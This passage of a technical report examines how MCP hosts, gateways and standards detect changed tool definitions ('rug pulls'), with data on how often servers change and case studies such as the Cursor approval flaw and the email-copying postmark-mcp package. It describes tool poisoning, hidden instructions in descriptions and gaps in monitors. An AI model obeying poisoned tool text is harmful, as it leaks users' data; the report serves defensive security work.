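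If the ticketing company used ChatGPT, the vendor's overnight release of version 4.2.0 would not change what the model reads. The support staff would keep the three approved tools, and `delete_ticket` would not appear. An administrator could press Refresh to fetch the new list. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, `delete_ticket` would be off by default, and ChatGPT would show the change to `export_records` as a diff. The administrator would review the changes and publish the update.

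Whoever refreshes the tool list needs permission to manage the app and a working connection to it. If the server filters the list by the caller's permissions, the refreshed list may show the tools available to the administrator rather than those available to a support agent.

The effect staff notice depends on the kind of change. OpenAI gives a new optional parameter as an example of an update that may keep working, so exports would probably continue after the vendor added an optional `send_to`. If the vendor made `send_to` required, calls based on the snapshot could fail until the administrator refreshed the tools.

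When a call fails because an app needs an update, ChatGPT doesn't tell the user or the administrator that an update is needed. In *MCP App updates / notification*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Shay-NoodleSeed complained that an updated app "simply stops working" for its users, who assume it is broken. A reply called this a known limitation.

Failed calls are therefore the administrator's main warning of a change, but they don't reveal every change. A rewritten description wouldn't cause an error, so the administrator could remain unaware of it until the next refresh. Until then, the snapshot would keep the new text from the model, but the server could already be behaving differently.

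Administrators can also weaken the default for new tools. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists three policies for actions an app adds later: enable them all, enable only those that read data, or disable them. Some apps don't offer this choice. The read-only option depends on correct labels, and a server can label a destructive tool as read-only.

OpenAI treats permissions at the outside service as a separate check. If the ticketing company widened its access token to include deletion, that wouldn't enable `delete_ticket` in ChatGPT. This blocks one harmless-looking way for a new tool to reach the model.

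However, defaults differ between plans. When OpenAI brought its Google Docs, Sheets and Slides actions into the Google Drive app, it left the actions off for Enterprise and Edu customers until an administrator enabled them, but turned them on for Business customers.

Public plugins also use a stored snapshot, but their developers can't update it alone. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez reported that a small edit to one description never reached ChatGPT, even after jbrodriguez deleted and reinstalled the plugin. According to the reply, the developer must create a new draft version, scan the server again, submit the draft for review and publish it after approval. A developer who wants to rename a tool should keep the old one running until the new version is public, since removing it could break the published version.

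### The OpenAI API fetches a new list

Developers who build their own applications can give a model access to an MCP server through OpenAI's Responses API. For the ticketing server, the request could include this entry:

```json
{
  "type": "mcp",
  "server_label": "ticketing",
  "server_url": "https://mcp.ticketing.example/mcp",
  "allowed_tools": ["search_tickets", "read_ticket", "export_records"],
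  "require_approval": {
    "never": { "tool_names": ["search_tickets", "read_ticket"] }
  }
}
```

The API fetches the tool list from the server and adds it to the response as an `mcp_list_tools` item. According to OpenAI, the API doesn't fetch the list again while that item remains in the conversation's context. The definitions therefore stay the same within a conversation, but the next conversation uses whatever the server offers at that time. The API has no setting for an approved digest.

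The `allowed_tools` setting is a list of names, so it would keep out `delete_ticket` but import the changed `export_records` with its new parameter. It would also have let through the rewritten fact-of-the-day tool in the WhatsApp demonstration, because that tool kept its name.

By default, the `require_approval` setting makes the API ask the application to approve each call separately before sending data to the server. The request shows the tool's name and arguments, so a careful reviewer could notice a stranger's address in `send_to`. In this example, the developer has turned approval off for the first two tools, so a poisoned description could lead the model to put confidential text into a search query without anyone seeing it.

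OpenAI warns that servers may change a tool's behaviour unexpectedly. It advises developers to prefer servers run by the service providers themselves, and to log and review the data they share.

An application could hash the definitions in `mcp_list_tools`, but the model may have read them by the time the response arrives. It would be better for the application to fetch the list itself beforehand and compare it with the approval record, though a hostile server could recognise the application and send OpenAI a different list. The application can avoid this by supplying its own definitions as ordinary functions and making the MCP calls itself.

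### Definitions in the application's source code

Vercel's `mcp-to-ai-sdk` automates that last approach. A developer runs it once with the server's address, and it writes a source file for the tools it finds. In Vercel's example, the code generated for a tool contains the tool's description, its input schema and a function that calls the tool by a fixed name on the live server.

The developer can delete tools, rewrite descriptions for a particular model or restrict the accepted arguments. Later changes to the definitions go through code review.

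Vercel estimates that the tool definitions from GitHub's MCP server take up about 50,000 tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Most agents need only a few of those tools.

Vercel's claim that this prevents prompt injection through descriptions holds only if someone reads the first copy, because the generator also copies descriptions that are already malicious. Tool results still come from the server, and Vercel tells developers to treat them as untrusted. A developer could periodically check the copy against the server by running the generator again and inspecting the differences, or by using Vercel's newer `fingerprintTools` function to compare the live definitions with stored digests.

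### Microsoft's drift alerts

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) is a draft specification for software that inspects tool calls and their results. Its requirements, marked MUST, apply only to software built to the specification. Two of its components detect changed tools.

The security scanner stores separate SHA-256 hashes of each registered tool's description and schema. If either hash later differs, the scanner must report a rug pull with the severity "critical". The drift detector compares whole snapshots of a server's tools and grades each difference as "info", "warning" or "critical".

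The two components can disagree about the same event:

| Change | Scanner | Drift detector |
|---|---|---|
| New description under an old name, as in the WhatsApp demonstration | Critical | Info |
| `export_records` gains the optional `send_to` parameter | Critical | Warning |
| `delete_ticket` appears | No earlier fingerprint to compare | Warning |
| `read_ticket` disappears | Nothing to compare | Critical |

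The drift detector grades changes mostly by whether they will break existing software, which is reasonable for an operations team to monitor but a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. A security team that read only the critical alerts would see the missing `read_ticket` but not the attack on WhatsApp users.

The detector's rules also miss some changes. They cover added and removed parameters and changes to types, descriptions and lists of required fields. Marking `export_token` for copying into an HTTP header would change the schema's fingerprint, but none of the detailed comparisons would detect it. The draft defines an alert type for a changed schema fingerprint but doesn't assign it a severity.

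A more serious problem is that the detector can set its baseline without a person's approval. If it has no earlier snapshot, it must adopt the current one and report no drift, which is trust on first use. The draft prescribes the same response when a comparison fails, so an error could turn a server's current tools into the new baseline. That conflicts with the draft's principle that every component must deny access after an error.

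Neither component blocks a changed tool by itself. Before forwarding a call, the gateway checks lists of denied, allowed and sensitive tool names, then a limit on the number of calls. This check doesn't use the fingerprints, and an empty list of allowed tools permits everything. An operator would have to connect the alerts to these lists, for example by adding a changed tool to the denied list until someone reviews it.

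### The Cursor flaw and approval in coding tools

A Cursor project can list its MCP servers in `.cursor/mcp.json`, a file that colleagues can share through the code repository. In August 2025, the security company Check Point disclosed a flaw in how Cursor remembered approvals of these servers (CVE-2025-54136).

Cursor tied the approval to the server's name in the file. An attacker who could write to the repository could add a harmless server, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command that started it:

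```diff
 "ticketing": {
-  "command": "/opt/ticketing/bin/ticketing-mcp"
+  "command": "/tmp/collect-files"
 }
```

Cursor would start the second program without asking because the user had already approved `ticketing`, and the attacker didn't need to deceive the model. Cursor would start it again whenever the user opened the project, which gave the attacker lasting access to the machine.

Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3, released in late July 2025. The editor now prompts the user for approval again after any change to an approved entry, and Check Point found that even adding a single space triggered the prompt. Prompting after every edit would be tiresome for tool definitions, but people seldom edit a launch command.

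The fix covers the configuration entry but not the definitions that the server sends. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server's launch command never changed, so a check on the entry would not have produced a prompt.

Other coding tools also asked users to approve servers but not changed tool definitions. According to its 2025 documentation, Microsoft's editor VS Code asked users to trust a server before its first start and again after its configuration changed. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked before using a server from a shared project file. By early 2026, it also refreshed its tool list automatically when a server sent a change notice, and its permission rules identified each tool by server name and tool name. A rule that allowed `export_records` would therefore still apply after the tool's definition changed. Both products change quickly and may since have added a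 check on definitions.

Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most MCP clients did not ask users to approve a tool again when its description changed. Beretta, Carlock and Pease observed in Elastic's article on MCP attacks that users sometimes let an agent make several calls without checking the tools' definitions or inputs, which makes prompts for individual calls less effective.

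Users of such clients can put a separate program between the client and the server. The open-source Trail of Bits wrapper, `mcp-context-protector`, pins the server's instructions, tool descriptions and parameter schemas. This gives an existing client the missing check on definitions, provided that every connection goes through the wrapper.

### The NSA's information sheet

On 20 May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued an information sheet, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. According to the sheet, a server that a user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without approval, and users often don't know about the change or get a chance to refuse it. One of its examples is the WhatsApp demonstration.

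The NSA doesn't recommend a direct remedy, such as having hosts hash tool definitions, store an approved copy or ask for approval again after a change. It does suggest logging hashes of results or output when feasible. Those hashes would help investigators establish what a tool returned, but they wouldn't reveal a new description before the model read it.

Several other recommendations bear on changed tools:

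- Organisations should be cautious about discovering tools dynamically unless they can also verify their origin or check authorisation.
- They should keep an inventory of their MCP agents and tools, with versions and patch history.
- They should scan their networks periodically and compare the reports to find new or modified services. This would reveal an unauthorised server, but the recommendation doesn't extend to comparing the tools that a known server offers.
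- Developers can extend MCP with signed messages that expire, though signatures do little against a hostile operator.

These are all suggestions. The sheet also predates the July revision and refers to the November 2025 specification.

mcp-warden's *MCP security checklist* tells teams to pin versions, hash tool definitions, send alerts about drift and review changes before accepting them. This advice is sound. The checklist presents it as mirroring guidance from Invariant Labs, OWASP and the NSA together, but the part about hashing definitions doesn't come from the NSA's sheet.

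### OWASP's requirements

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes several documents on MCP that differ in status. The best known is its list of the ten main MCP risks, which OWASP still labels a beta. The list includes tool poisoning, tampered software dependencies and unapproved "shadow" servers. Its short descriptions explain the risks but do not require hashes or renewed approval.

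LatticeFlow's catalogue of AI controls has more detailed controls for the tool-poisoning entry. They call for signed schemas, hashes checked against trusted values, and approval of schema changes by more than one person. Most companies that connect to an outside vendor couldn't impose that approval rule, because the vendor owns the schemas.

OWASP GenAI Security Project's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025) advises customers on finding servers safely, limiting their access and keeping people involved in decisions. A February 2026 OWASP guide for developers who build servers calls for signed, version-pinned and formally approved tools, according to FlowHunt's *MCP Security Checklist*. Developers can test this by changing one character of a tool's description and confirming that the tool no longer loads.

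In that test, the server checks the signature, so the customer gets no independent check on the vendor.

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a catalogue of testable requirements now at version 1.0, contains the closest official match to an approval record. Its Level 1 requirements are for all AI applications, Level 2 for those that handle sensitive data or make important decisions, and Level 3 for critical uses. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems. The requirements bind only organisations that adopt the standard or accept it in a contract.

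The text that contributors merged into the MCP chapter for version 1.0 includes these:

| Requirement | Level |
|---|---|
| In production, connect only to listed servers, identified by name, version and registry | 1 |
| Keep a hash or versioned snapshot of tool definitions, and require new approval before anyone can call a changed tool | 2 |
| Attach signed details of the author, time and approver to each schema | 2 |
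| Use signatures to check that schemas are authentic and unaltered | 3 |

The second requirement matches what the ticketing company's host would do with D1 to D4, and a company could cite it when buying an AI application. But the wording leaves three gaps. It applies only to calls, so a host could comply while still letting the model read the changed description. The fact-of-the-day tool caused harm without being called. The requirement also names only two times to check, after a change notice and in a new session, but a server can skip the notice and the July revision has no sessions. Finally, it covers changed definitions but doesn't mention new tools, so `delete_ticket` might not need approval under it.

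## How often published servers and tools change

Under OWASP's requirement, someone has to approve every changed tool again. How much work that takes depends on how often tools change. Researchers published several measurements in 2026, but the largest was of the official MCP registry, a public catalogue where developers list their servers. A registry entry contains a short description of the server, the packages with its code and the addresses of its remote endpoints, but no tool definitions. The registry therefore can't show the changes that D1 to D3 would detect for the ticketing company.

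### Registry records

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole registry in August 2026. It held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version's description, packages and remote endpoints with those of the next.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
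|---|---|---|
| Any of the three fields | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| Text or destination changed under stable identifiers | About 3,610 | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten (part of the row above) | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Remote endpoint moved to another host (also part of it) | 370 | 4.2% |

The first row looks alarming partly because it excludes servers with only one version. The 4,547 servers are 21% of the whole registry.

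Kraishan calls the changes in the second row "silent". Most of them are rewritten registry descriptions, which may be no more than better advertising.

The 370 moved endpoints are more serious. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of them was hostile, and most were probably ordinary migrations. But neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes one possible takeover, in which an attacker reclaims an abandoned account name that a registry entry still points to. Its audit covered 67,057 servers at one point in time, so it doesn't show how often entries change.

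A host with its own approval record would keep calling the old address, but a client that looks up the server by its registry name could follow the move without asking for approval. Since fewer than 2% of registry servers moved in the period, a company could check every move by hand.

Kraishan also scanned source code for security weaknesses. Among the 6,699 servers with several versions and available code, those with a change under stable identifiers had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If 10% of the unchanged servers had a finding, for example, about 25% of the changed servers would have one.

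Kraishan suggests that careless development may cause both the description changes and the scanner's findings, so the association doesn't show that changing a description makes a server less safe. Project size may also explain it, because a larger project probably has more releases and gives the scanner more code to flag. In a separate model of all scanned servers, Kraishan found that the odds of a finding roughly doubled with each unit of the logarithm of the file count, but the 2.96 isn't adjusted for size. Most of the findings are servers that accept network connections without authentication, and 44% of the scanner's findings in a hand-checked sample were false. A company could use frequent changes to decide which servers to inspect first, but not as evidence of a rug pull.

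### Registry descriptions

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked the same registry using copies saved by a scanning service. The 120 observations cover 88.6 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026, while the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers. At each observation, Bharti computed one SHA-256 digest of a server's whole record and another of its description.

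Within 30 days, 11.9% of the records and 3.3% of the descriptions had changed. The figure for records looks fairly stable, since it was between 11.4% and 12.3% in three groups of servers followed over separate 30-day periods. The description here is the registry's summary of a whole server, of at most 100 characters, and not the text that a model reads about each tool.

On a typical day, 1.465% of the records changed. It is tempting to turn this into a monthly figure by compounding. If every server had the same chance of changing each day, the share with at least one change after 30 days would be

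1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8%

This is three times what Bharti measured. The formula treats each day's changes as random across servers, but the same servers change repeatedly. Suppose one server out of 100 changes every day and the other 99 never do. The daily rate is 1%, and compounding predicts that 26 servers will have changed after 30 days, but only one has.

Changes in the real registry are also concentrated in a few servers, though less extremely. Among servers that Bharti could follow across at least ten intervals, 75.2% never changed, and the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes.

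A company with 40 servers therefore needs to know both how many servers' records change and how many changes there are in total. At the registry's rates, it would see nearly 18 changes a month, in the records of about five servers. Bharti confused the two measures in the paper's first version, estimating the registry's daily description changes from the share of servers that changed, which gave about 20 a day instead of the corrected 38.7.

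#### Re-checking the servers that changed most

To test whether reviewers could save time by re-auditing only the servers that change most, Bharti ranked servers by their changes during the first 44 or 60 days, then checked which ones changed afterwards. Re-auditing the top 5% would have caught only about a fifth of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed later, or about a tenth if servers that joined after the ranking are counted.

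Servers that have changed before are more likely to change again. In one comparison, 13.8% of the servers that had rewritten their description did so again in the next period, compared with 2.8% of the others. But after 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 servers had changed their description. A 5% budget covers 609 servers, so with a larger budget, nearly all the additional servers would have to come from the thousands with no recorded change.

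The ranking also can't include servers that haven't arrived yet, and new servers change most often. In a group that Bharti followed for ten weeks, the rate of record changes fell from 20.2 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. Kraishan similarly found that at least half of the servers that changed did so on the day of their first version.

Bharti recommends reviewing a description whenever its digest changes and reviewing the whole catalogue periodically. Bharti runs a commercial scanner with this policy, but published the registry data and code behind the recommendation. A host with 40 servers hardly needs a ranking, since it can compare every digest automatically and have people review only the ones that differ.

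### Tool definitions across versions

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the tools themselves. They collected server names from the hosting platform Smithery, the model-sharing site ModelScope and lists on GitHub, then matched them with packages on npm. This gave them 1,461 packages with version histories. After removing the packages they couldn't run, they had 515 servers with 9,273 versions and 6,436 distinct tools.

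By the latest version, 32.5% of the tools in the servers' initial versions had changed and 22.1% were gone. The most common change was rewriting a tool's description, followed by adding a tool.

The 54.6% covers a different length of time for each server, so it is not a rate. It counts each changed tool once, but a host that compares digests at every release would raise an alert each time the tool changed. The sample contains only servers that still run, and abandoned projects may have changed less. Still, the figure suggests that approval of a server's first version will probably become outdated for about half of its tools.

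Liu and colleagues also checked 1,869 remote servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. A company that relies on small remote servers may lose access to more tools because of outages than because of review.

#### Effects on agents' work

Liu and colleagues built a test from 123 of the servers to measure how tool changes affect agents. A language model wrote 201 tasks for the servers, and another model then rewrote their code in up to five rounds, for example by adding a tool or editing a description. Twelve models attempted the tasks before and after the changes, and a separate model scored the results from 1 to 10.

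| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |

In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original ticket tool accepted city names, and the agent found all the trains. The parameter description was then rewritten to mention that the agent could look up station codes first. The agent looked them up, searched only one pair of stations and missed trains between the others. The new text was harmless and probably meant to help, but the score fell from 10 to 5.

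The size of the decline is less certain than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could solve with the original tools, which gave those tools an advantage. They also tested 50 real historical versions of servers, where scores were 4.1% to 12.3% lower than on the current versions. They take this as confirmation, but in this test the older tools did worse. Both tests show that agents do less well when the tools differ from the ones the tasks were written for, but not that real updates usually lower agents' scores. Newer models may also cope better with changed tools.

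A digest alert can therefore help with reliability as well as security. Someone who learns that the ticket tool has changed can rerun a few familiar tasks before releasing the new definition.

### The review load for 40 servers

In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) provide the best available basis for an estimate. They installed 604 releases of 39 local servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and asked each release for its tool list. Twenty-six of the servers were official reference servers and 13 were popular ones from other developers. Across the 565 pairs of successive releases, 2,004 existing tools had a changed definition and 907 tools were new.

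The estimate for a company with 40 servers assumes that:

- its servers have the same mix of official and third-party as the sample, and change at the same pace;
- it installs every release, and one administrator decides for all users;
- each changed or new tool takes three minutes to review.

If the company hashes whole definitions, the number of alerts per year is

(2,004 + 907) × 40/39 × 12/21 ≈ 1,700

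or about 33 a week. Ameur and colleagues also counted how many changes would need approval under less strict rules, which gives the other rows:

| What triggers a review, besides new tools | In the sample, over 21 months | 40 servers, per year | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,911 | About 1,700 | 85 |
| Any change to the input schema | 2,104 | About 1,230 | 62 |
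| An input schema that accepts something new | 1,552 | About 910 | 45 |
| A schema change that could break old calls | 1,524 | About 890 | 45 |

Most companies with 40 servers can spare two weeks of one person's time per year. However, that figure is an average, and the workload depends heavily on which servers a company uses. The 13 third-party servers account for 1,895 of the 2,004 changed tools. Excluding new tools, a company would review about 96 changes per year if all its servers changed as often as the official ones, and about 3,330 if they all changed as often as the third-party ones.

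The estimate could also be too high or too low. Ameur and colleagues took at most 20 releases from each package, so they probably missed some changes. A company that updates its local servers once a quarter would see fewer changes, because several edits to the same tool would merge into one. It could also put off reviewing new tools until somebody wants them, which would remove nearly a third of the alerts.

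Grouping similar changes also reduces review work. One mobile-automation server in the sample added two arguments to 37 tools, and a reviewer could judge that once instead of 37 times. At the sample's pace, 40 servers would produce about 330 release comparisons a year, or six a week, some with no changes.

#### Why registry figures give a different answer

Bharti's data show 2.04 description changes per 1,000 registry entries per day. At that rate, 40 servers would produce about 30 changes per year, compared with 1,700 tool alerts. The two figures are compatible because the registry description is a 100-character summary of the server, which a vendor can change independently of the tools.

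A company also can't estimate the rate of tool changes by multiplying the registry's number of new versions by an average number of changes per version, because that average varies widely between types of server. In Ameur and colleagues' sample, a new release changed 0.3 tools on average for official servers and 8.3 for third-party servers. To measure the rate, someone would have to fetch the tool lists of many servers repeatedly. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a public dataset of MCP servers, includes tool schemas but not yet successive versions, which its developers have left for future releases.

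Ameur and colleagues' sample also contains no remote servers. The ticketing vendor's server is remote, as are many servers from large companies. Google Cloud warns that it may change the tools, parameters and descriptions of its remote servers at any time without notice, while their addresses stay the same.

### What an alert is worth when most changes are routine

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained why security alarms are so often false even when the detector is good. If *I* is an intrusion and *A* an alarm, then Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

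P(*I* | *A*) = P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) / [P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) + P(not *I*) P(*A* | not *I*)]

In Axelsson's example, a computer system writes a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intruders. A detector that catches all 20 but wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless records raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson expected staff to soon learn to ignore the alarms.

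A tool-definition digest is an extreme case because it flags every change, hostile or not. Both conditional probabilities are therefore 1, and the formula reduces to P(*I* | *A*) = P(*I*). The probability that an alert is hostile equals the share of all changes that are hostile. If one of the 40 servers turned hostile every ten years, the administrator would read about 17,000 alerts for each attack.

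The true rate of attacks through hidden instructions is unknown. Kraishan's scanner found no obvious hidden instructions for the model in any of the 14,353 servers whose code it scanned, which suggests that such attacks are rare. But the scanner could extract tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories, relied on known patterns, and couldn't see what a remote server sends to its clients.

Experience with other approval prompts suggests that users refuse few requests, even dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic also gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session in which it had replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

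Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative to these prompts, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. But smaller studies suggest the same thing. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people who review AI-written code tend to approve more of it over time and scrutinize it less.

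Digest alerts are more useful than this suggests, for two reasons. First, Axelsson's security officer had to catch an intruder who was already inside, whereas a host that withholds a changed tool stops the attack before the alert appears. The company stays safe if an administrator ignores the alert, and the danger comes from approving the change without reading it. Second, people don't approve everything by reflex. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, against 3% of the individual permission prompts. An administrator who sees one comparison per release, six times a week, may likewise read it more carefully than 33 separate dialogs.

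### Accepting some changes automatically

A host could reduce the review load by accepting changes that look harmless, but most software already accepts all changes. In September 2026, Ameur and colleagues examined eight MCP clients, software development kits and scanners. Of the six whose behaviour they could determine, none prompted the user to approve a tool again after its input schema changed to accept more inputs.

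Accepting updates by version number is the weakest rule. By convention, minor and patch releases shouldn't break existing software, but *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a research review, found that a notable share of these releases on npm and Maven, a Java registry, do break it. A server's publisher also chooses its version number.

Another rule would accept any schema change that keeps old calls valid, which protects programs from breaking but doesn't limit what an agent can do. Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, let the caller choose the shell. Every old call still worked, but a company's restrictions on commands for one shell might not work in another. Of the 580 compatible schema changes in the sample, 412 allowed new input. Ameur and colleagues judged that at least 76 of those affected something important, such as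 where data goes or how a command runs.

They propose a stricter rule, under which the host asks for a review whenever the new schema accepts a value that the old one didn't. This would have caught all 412 with 645 reviews in total, only 28 more than the compatibility rule and about half as many as reviewing every schema change. They also tested the rule on synthetic schemas and fixed two errors that had let some widened schemas through.

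The main objection to the rule is that it ignores changes to text. In the sample, 807 of the 2,004 changes affected only a tool's description or title, and the host would accept all of them. Invariant Labs' rug pull against WhatsApp users was a change of this kind. The rule would also miss new text in a parameter's description, like the advice that misled the train-ticket agent. Ameur and colleagues state that their rule doesn't cover instructions hidden in descriptions. Skipping text changes would save more work than any other exception, but it would allow the attack that digests were meant to stop.

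The rule also has a gap that affects the ticketing company. JSON Schema allows undeclared fields unless a schema forbids them, and the approved schema of `export_records` doesn't forbid them. It therefore already accepted a `send_to` argument with any value, although the model had no reason to send one before the vendor described it. The new version accepts only text there, so a host following the rule would treat the change as a restriction and accept it without asking. The host can close this gap by rejecting undeclared arguments itself and comparing the schemas as if both forbade them.

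The safest changes to accept automatically are those that leave all text unchanged and only restrict the accepted input, such as by lowering the maximum for a number. Ameur and colleagues count 333 pure restrictions in the sample, some of which may also have changed the text, so accepting these changes automatically would spare the administrator at most one in six reviews of changed tools. Even with such a change, the code behind the tool could change too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ProbeID* that 7 of 59 real tools changed their responses over eleven weeks although their version numbers stayed the same.

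## Server changes that leave the digest unchanged

If the digest of `export_records` still matches D3, the hashed text is the same as the text the administrator approved, apart from the negligible chance of a collision. The match doesn't show that the text was safe at approval or that the same code still answers calls. The tool's behavior also depends on the vendor's program, its settings, the libraries it loads, the services it contacts and the data it holds, none of which is part of the tool definition. The definition can also refer to a remote schema whose text the digest doesn't cover.

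A change to any of them can leave the tool definitions identical. Hostile developers make such changes on purpose, but security fixes, rollbacks and reinstallations cause them too.

### The postmark-mcp release

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that an npm package named `postmark-mcp` was copying its users' emails to its developer. The package let AI applications send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. According to Koi, the developer had copied the code of Postmark's own MCP server from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every message to an address linked to the developer. Postmark's *Security Alert* gives the same sequence and adds that the company had not published its MCP server on npm.

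The tool definitions almost certainly stayed the same. Koi writes of version 1.0.16 that "Nothing else changes", and The Hacker News (2025) also describes a one-line difference. Adding a recipient inside the sending code doesn't change the name, description or input schema that the server lists, so comparing digests of the definitions would have found no difference. This is an inference from the two reports' descriptions of the code, because neither shows the definitions from versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 side by side.

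Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were leaking. That estimate starts from 1,500 downloads a week and assumes a fifth of them were in active use. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, so the true number of victims is uncertain and may be much smaller.

According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16, the harmful one, on 17 September. The 15 harmless versions were therefore current for about two days, although Koi's article describes a tool that can be legitimate for months. A company that had pinned version 1.0.15 would have kept the harmless code, but one that first installed the package after 17 September would normally have received, approved and pinned version 1.0.16.

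The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but that did not remove copies people had already installed. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists 1.0.16 as the first version with the malicious code. A company that records the exact release of each local server can check its records against such entries.

### When the older release is the dangerous one

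The newer release of `postmark-mcp` was the harmful one. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, describe the opposite case, in which a call is safe on a server's newer release and harmful on an older one. They sent identical calls to unmodified releases of four servers and recorded the effects locally, without creating anything in real GitHub or Azure accounts.

| Server | Newer release | Older release | Relevant definition |
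|---|---|---|---|
| MCP project's Git server, 2025.12.18 and 2025.11.25 | Rejected the call | Created a file | Same |
| DBHub, a database server, 0.22.6 and 0.22.2 | Rejected the call in read-only mode | Changed the database despite read-only mode | Same |
| GitHub's server, v1.4.0 and v1.3.0 | Requested a private repository | Requested a public repository | Changed |
| Microsoft's Azure server, beta.32 and beta.31 | Turned public network access off | Turned public network access on | Changed |

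The Git result repeated in all three runs, and the DBHub result in all five. In both cases, the newer release fixed a security flaw without changing the relevant definition. A customer comparing digests would not notice if the operator went back to the flawed release or had never installed the fix.

The GitHub case depends on an optional field named `private`. A call that omits the field creates a private repository in v1.4.0 but a public one in v1.3.0, so a model that has read the v1.4.0 definition can correctly leave it out. A host that fetched the tool list after a rollback would see a changed digest. But a call that the model has already written, and that is waiting for a person's confirmation, can still reach the older release with its arguments unchanged and its approval in force.

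Kim and Kang reproduced this behind an unchanged address. After a model wrote a call from the v1.4.0 definition, the researchers held the call until they had replaced all four running copies of the server with v1.3.0. Every held call requested a public repository. The same reversal occurred when old and new copies ran side by side behind a load balancer and a call reached an old one.

A change notice did not solve the problem in another test. OpenAI's coding agent Codex held 12 calls from GPT-5.6 Sol for permission while the researchers changed a test tool's default. The server announced that its tool list had changed, but all 12 calls still ran with the new default.

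A host can reduce this risk by comparing digests again after a person confirms a call, and discarding the call if the definition has changed since the model read it. This check would catch the GitHub and Azure cases in the table. The host can also write the approved defaults into every call. An explicit `"private": true` produced a private repository on both GitHub releases. But this works only if the older release supports the field, and the older Azure server ignored the network option.

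Neither measure helps with the Git and DBHub cases, or when the program is the same but the session behind it differs. Kim and Kang had a model request a task list from OpenClaw, an AI agent system, in an empty session. After a reconnection, the same call returned a task from another session in all three runs.

### Tying a call to a release

Kim and Kang propose *formation-consistent dispatch*, where "formation" means the moment when the model writes a call. Their design adds the link that an ordinary `tools/call` request lacks between a call and the definition that the model read:

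1. The operator registers each release with a signed manifest, which lists the program, its settings and the tool definitions.
2. When the host fetches the tool list, a gateway on the operator's side sends a signed credential with each definition. The credential names the release behind it.
3. The host stores the credentials and keeps them out of the model's prompt. When the model writes a call, the host attaches the credential that came with the definition the model had read.
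4. The gateway sends the call to that exact release if it is still running.
5. If the operator has retired the release, the gateway may use one replacement. Software must have checked this replacement for this particular call, and recorded it when the model wrote the call.
6. A last check, immediately before the action takes place, confirms that the program about to act is the registered one.

Step 5 relies on an analysis of source code. A person first writes a profile of the function concerned, and software uses it to derive every effect that a call could have on the replacement. Let *E* be the call's actual effects, *S* the derived summary and *C* the effects that the call was allowed to have. The replacement qualifies if

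*E* ⊆ *S* ⊆ *C*

The software checks the second relation, that the summary stays within what was allowed. The first holds only if the profile's author understood the code correctly.

Kim and Kang tested the method on six calls to create a GitHub repository, all written and approved under v1.4.0. Three set `"private": true` and three omitted the field. The researchers then retired v1.4.0 and left v1.3.0 as the only replacement.

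| Policy | Calls stating `private` that completed | Calls omitting `private` that completed | Calls needing a new approval | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning to v1.4.0 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Blanket approval of v1.3.0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 | 0 |

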